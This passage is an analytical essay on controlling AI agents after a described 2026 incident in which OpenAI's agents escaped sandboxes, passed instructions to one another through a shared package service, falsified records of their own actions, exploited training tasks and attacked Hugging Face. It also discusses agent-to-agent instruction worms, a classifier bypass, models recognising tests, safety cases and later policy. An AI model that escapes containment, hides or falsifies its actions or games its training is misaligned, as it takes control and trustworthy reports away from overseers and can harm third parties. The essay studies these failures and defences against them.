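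Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*, published before the July attack, makes a related argument. Employers have always had to supervise people who might cheat them, and the techniques they have developed, though neither free nor perfect, work well enough that most people are comfortable hiring others. Many of these techniques should also work with agents, and some should work better. For example, a developer can record everything an agent does and rerun a task with different instructions, which an employer can't do with an employee. The essay acknowledges that some organisations will fail to supervise their agents properly, but predicts that people will learn by trial and error, as they have with other new technologies.

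But an employee is one person who works at human speed, and few managers have supervised anything like the 700 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face.

### Barriers that help but are not enough

Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, writes of virtual machines, which many developers rely on to keep agents apart from the real computer, "It won't work". He quotes the security company Trail of Bits, where a researcher had suspected that a version of GPT-5.6 for cyber work could break out of a virtual machine, and how often it did so "removed all doubt". Trail of Bits concludes that an off-the-shelf virtual machine is no longer enough, because it has too many features that an agent can attack.

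That claim rules out treating a standard product as a guarantee, but it doesn't rule out a machine with fewer features or a virtual machine with other barriers around it.

Green raises a problem that stronger sandboxes would not fix. In July, agents in separate sandboxes left instructions for one another on a shared service, and those instructions changed what the recipients did. In a passage that Willison quotes, Green asks readers to imagine the same thing happening between people's AI assistants, through email and shared documents. That setup would have what a worm needs, a worm being a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. Each agent could stay inside its own sandbox while the harmful instructions travelled between them. Green reports that OpenAI has published evidence that models will pass on instructions of this sort, though nobody has seen such a worm outside a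 test.

The arithmetic of epidemics gives an idea of how much protection is enough. Let *R* be the average number of further agents that each affected agent affects. Suppose an affected agent writes to 20 others and 10% of them follow the instructions, so that *R* is 2. After ten rounds, one affected agent has led to about 1,000 new ones in the latest round alone. If a filter reduces the share that follow the instructions from 10% to 4%, *R* falls to 0.8. Each round is then smaller than the last, and the whole outbreak averages

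1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 agents.

The filter still lets through two-fifths of what got through before, so it cannot guarantee the safety of any particular agent. It may still protect the population, because it lowers *R* to 0.8 and the outbreak dies out. If agents become 50% more likely to follow the instructions, *R* rises to 1.2 and the outbreak grows again. A small change in either the filter or the agents can therefore determine whether an outbreak spreads.

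In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, an essay for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, Ritika Verma (2026) argues that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do, and that people can't contain or control what they can't see. The summer's incidents support her argument, since OpenAI took about a week to learn that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

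### Accidents that careful people still have

The sociologist Charles Perrow gave a reason to expect failures even from companies that do everything right. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he argued that the parts of some systems can interact in ways that no designer planned, with effects that spread too quickly for operators to work out what is happening. He called the resulting accidents "normal" because they follow from the design of the system, however well people manage it, and not because they are frequent.

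Safety devices don't necessarily help, because each one adds a part that can interact with the others. OpenAI's package service was meant to let agents work without the open internet, but they used it to exchange messages and to escape. The security researcher Johann Rehberger found a way to make Claude Code run a malicious program despite the classifier that approves its commands. Willison relays that in a few runs, Claude noticed the program and tried to stop it, but the classifier blocked the command.

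Perrow concluded that society should redesign some technologies and abandon others. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) accepts his diagnosis but not his remedy. It argues that a society can also accept the risk of an occasional accident if it judges that preferable to rebuilding the technology from scratch, and that accidents teach people how to prevent the next ones.

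Its main example is the Morris worm. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a student at Cornell, released a program meant to measure the size of the network. A bug made it spread out of control, and within hours it had reached about 6,000 machines, roughly 10% of the internet. A handful of administrators who happened to know one another improvised a defence. Five weeks later Carnegie Mellon University announced the first emergency response team for computer security, with four part-time workers. The foundation calls such accidents a gift when people can work out what happened, because they expose weaknesses without an enemy behind them, as the worm did.

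The example is less reassuring than the foundation intends. The worldwide network of response teams took until about 2005 to build, and when a serious virus struck in 1999, much of the world still had no team. The foundation says nobody has two decades this time. It also points out that, unlike OpenAI, malicious groups who deploy swarms of agents will not publish incident reports afterwards.

### No second try

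In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who heads a non-profit concerned with AI risk, argue that engineers usually get difficult things right only after failures, but that nobody would survive to learn from a superintelligence with the wrong goals. People can practise on weaker systems, but this can't establish whether a method will still work on an AI able to overpower its makers, so the first attempt at that level would have to succeed. Bostrom also argues that control has to come beforehand, but Yudkowsky and Soares put more emphasis on how rarely engineers succeed first time.

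They require something close to a guarantee for such a system, because accepting a risk makes sense when people will still be around to reconsider it, and an ongoing contest only if the defenders survive each round.

The argument can also be put as a matter of degree. Suppose companies have to go through 50 serious incidents before they learn to run agents safely, and that a share *s* of such incidents do damage that nobody can repair. If the incidents are independent, the chance of at least one irreparable incident along the way is

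1 − (1 − *s*)^50.

If *s* is one in 10,000, the chance of disaster is about 0.5%, and trial and error looks sensible. The chance rises to about 40% if *s* is one in 100, and disaster is almost certain if *s* is one in ten. People who compare AI to electricity expect *s* to remain tiny, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to approach 1 when an AI becomes far more capable than people.

Past incidents don't provide enough evidence to choose between them. By the rule of three, even 30 serious incidents without irreparable damage would show only that *s* was below about 10%, and only for agents like the ones involved. No one has shown that a dangerous jump in capability will come in one step, either. If agents improve gradually, *s* may rise gradually too, and people might see the damage getting worse in time to stop.

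### Can people correct errors while they are still small?

Most of the dispute is about this question. People who expect ordinary methods to work think that a dangerous tendency will first appear in a weak form, that somebody will notice it, and that the fix will still work on the next model. Their opponents doubt at least one of these predictions.

Narayanan and Kapoor count the summer's incidents as evidence for their side because the agents' behaviour became widely known while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their tracks, and because the public reaction was fierce. But agents that are bad at hiding are easier to catch. If a more careful agent had done something similar in July, it would not have appeared in anyone's list of incidents, so the evidence shows only that some failures come to light early.

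Zvi's LessWrong post *Anthropic isn’t talking in that much detail in public* calls it "highly fortunate" that the agents broke into Hugging Face, because otherwise nobody would know about the severe failures inside OpenAI. He worries that the company's whole approach is fatally flawed. The public did learn of the failures only because another company had suffered from them. It is less clear that OpenAI would have remained unaware, since it traced the attack to its own agents after an alert about its own systems.

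OpenAI's chronology partly supports both sides. Early signs did appear, as the optimists predict. The error was still small in May, when staff first saw the message board, and the company had two more warnings before the attack, but it did not correct the problem. Whether this is a reason for hope depends on whether companies have since become better at acting on such warnings.

### What has happened since the August hardening

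In August OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and strengthened its research systems. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) lists stronger isolation for untrusted code, tighter network restrictions, fewer permanent privileges and the removal of potentially vulnerable shared services. OpenAI also extended its monitoring to many more runs in which models use tools. It estimated that this added 20% to the computing cost of the monitored activity, and said that the wider security work had caused significant costs and delays.

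OpenAI now aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. Staff then have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm, and if they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. In July, the agents took nearly 13 hours to go from gaining a foothold to controlling several groups of Hugging Face's machines. If a similar attack raised a concern at the start, the new procedure could stop it with about 12 hours to spare. But agents that worked 13 times as fast would finish within the hour that the procedure allows. Verma worries about behaviour that the monitors miss, and the procedure doesn't help with that because it starts only when a concern surfaces.

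In September, about a month after OpenAI announced these measures, an agent got through a gap in its internet restrictions during training and queried a public chatbot. OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models. Within days it also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's test results, though it said this model was not among those it had paused.

These events show that the hardened barriers still had gaps and that OpenAI's training had not removed its newest models' tendency to overstep. The company's response also changed. In June, staff who investigated an alert advised that the test didn't need to be stopped, but in September the company halted its most advanced work because of one agent's conversation with a chatbot.

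We can't tell from the number of reports whether agents are getting out more or less often. Suppose agents break the rules ten times in one period and a company detects 20% of the cases, which gives two reports. After it improves its barriers and monitoring, they break the rules four times and it detects 75%, which gives three. Reports have gone up even though violations have fallen by more than half. Some of the cases that came to light in the autumn also happened before the hardening, such as the agents' use of the German wiki, which dates from May. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many runs took place under the new restrictions, so outsiders can't calculate a rate to compare with an earlier one.

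OpenAI next tried to find the remaining flaws itself. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, reports that OpenAI used its strongest models to attack its new offline training environment, and that they found ways past some of its boundaries. It also says the company was resuming frontier training with stronger defences. The defender is supposed to find the flaws first in such a contest, but these findings are also further evidence that a hardened environment can still have flaws. Outsiders have only OpenAI's word that the repairs were sufficient.

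### Who has to prove what?

If nobody can settle in advance whether an agent will behave, it matters who has to argue that it is safe. In many safety-critical industries, that burden falls on whoever wants to run the system. They produce a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed safety cases as a way for AI developers to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. "Safe enough" there means that the system doesn't pose an unacceptable risk, not that it is guaranteed to be safe.

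A small safety case for a booking agent might make one main claim, that the agent will not cost any other member a place, and support it like this:

1. The gym's software accepts a cancellation only from the member who holds the place. The evidence is a test in which one account tries to cancel another's booking.
2. The agent can write only to the gym, and the user approves each message. The evidence is the list of permitted addresses and a record of the approvals.
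3. The agent can hold no more than two bookings at a time. The evidence is a limit in a program that the agent can't change.

This is useful because a critic can challenge a particular step. They might ask whether the user reads the messages before approving them, or whether the agent can open a second account to get around the limit.

Shifting the burden of proof could have made a difference in June. The staff on call at OpenAI saw suspicious activity, but they needed a reason to stop the test and didn't think they had one. Under a safety case that claimed the agents could not communicate, the message board would have disproved that claim, and somebody would have had to justify continuing the test.

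On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers, including OpenAI, should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally these documents would amount to safety cases, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". It doubts that safety cases for AI can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because unexpected complexity appears at each new level of capability.

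The guidelines, which The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises, match the failures of the summer closely.

| What OpenAI recommends | What had gone wrong |
|---|---|
| Clean the training tasks and penalise models that exploit them | Training had rewarded agents for taking forbidden routes |
| Attack every service a model could touch, to find its flaws first | Agents turned the package service into a message board and a way out |
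| Store records of agents' activity so that nobody can alter them | Agents had falsified records of their own actions |
| Monitor runs live and pause a run automatically after a serious alert | Staff saw warnings but let the tests continue |
| Track whether models recognise tests, and set levels that block further training | Newer models increasingly recognised that they were being tested |

OpenAI recommends hiding a model's written reasoning from the automated graders used in training. A model that is penalised for writing "I will cheat" may learn to stop writing it instead of learning not to cheat, and monitors would then lose one of their best sources of evidence.

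The table shows that OpenAI has learned from its failures, but each recommendation responds to something that had already happened or that testers had already measured. The method is weakest against hazards that nobody imagined, which a safety case can omit even if it covers every listed hazard carefully. If OpenAI had written a safety case in April, it would probably have covered internet access but might not have mentioned agents asking one another for help.

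The cost of an omission can be put in numbers. Let *p* be the chance of serious harm if the safety case has left nothing out, and let *q* be the chance that it has left out something important. All that the case can establish is that

chance of harm ≤ *p* + *q*.

Suppose the evidence shows that *p*, the risk from the listed hazards, is one in a million, but experience suggests that one safety case in 100 misses a serious hazard. The safety case can then support an upper limit of only about 1% on the total risk, and more evidence about the listed hazards will hardly lower that limit. The true risk may be much smaller, because a missed hazard doesn't always cause harm. But a developer who quotes one in a million as the total risk is claiming more than the safety case shows.

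Developers can reduce *q* by searching for hazards methodically and by asking people who had no part in designing the system to look for what it missed. They can also choose limits that work even against hazards nobody has listed. For example, if a training environment has no internet connection, developers don't have to predict what an agent might do online. An aircraft's safety case can also miss hazards, but engineers have spent decades investigating crashes, so few kinds of failure are entirely new. Frontier AI models last only months before a more capable one replaces them, and *q* may go up again each time.

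Another weakness is that the developer judges its own argument, whereas in aviation a regulator decides whether the argument is good enough. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group may review such decisions, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. The September guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, not use of the model by employees or customers. Zvi writes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that he doesn't know whether the proposal would be enough, but that it would be "miles ahead" of current practice if OpenAI carried out all of it.

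### Decisions since October

By 18 November OpenAI had introduced safety cases and was requiring a safety review before a model moved from research to use by employees, and again before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the attack on Hugging Face showed why nobody should rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. It also says that, given the current state of research, the responsible way to train frontier models is without live internet access. During training OpenAI relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring. After release, when a model needs wider access to be useful, OpenAI relies more on alignment and product controls.

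This is a reasonable way to divide the work, but it means that the strongest barriers are in the laboratory, while customers rely more on the model's good behaviour. The evidence for that behaviour comes largely from tests, which newer models are increasingly able to recognise.

On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI systems may surpass human abilities. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing each threshold, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather do without superintelligence than lose human control of the future by creating it. They also warned that even a system designed to act as people intend could be hard to control if it far exceeded human understanding.

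That moves OpenAI somewhat closer to Yudkowsky and Soares, at least on paper, because it accepts that companies should not find out by trial and error whether they can control a system far beyond human understanding. But its proposal would still let companies keep learning from failures below each threshold, and raise the limits as safeguards improve. OpenAI has found that models become harder to monitor as they become more capable, so the first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. In effect, companies would have to show that they can still detect small errors before they build a system that might make larger ones.

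OpenAI favours a measure called perplexity, used alongside other evaluations, for deciding when a model has reached a threshold. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and a lower figure is better. If the model gives each correct piece a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Measuring perplexity takes little computation, and it is hard for a model to hide its ability by performing badly in a conversation. But Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that figures from different laboratories are difficult to compare, and that perplexity misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much better at breaking out of a sandbox without reaching the threshold. Outsiders also can't check OpenAI's published figures, because the figures depend on the company's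 internal code.

The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits and what part governments would play. A few hours before OpenAI published it, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed laws on the pace of frontier development. Anthropic has also delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, a decision it says was unrelated to any safety incident. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027.

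Altman and Brockman want common standards partly because caution puts a company at a disadvantage. OpenAI says that it lost ground to competitors because of its September pause, and that it could not tell whether other laboratories were applying comparable standards. A company in that position has much less reason to stop for a small error that nobody outside has noticed than for a serious incident.
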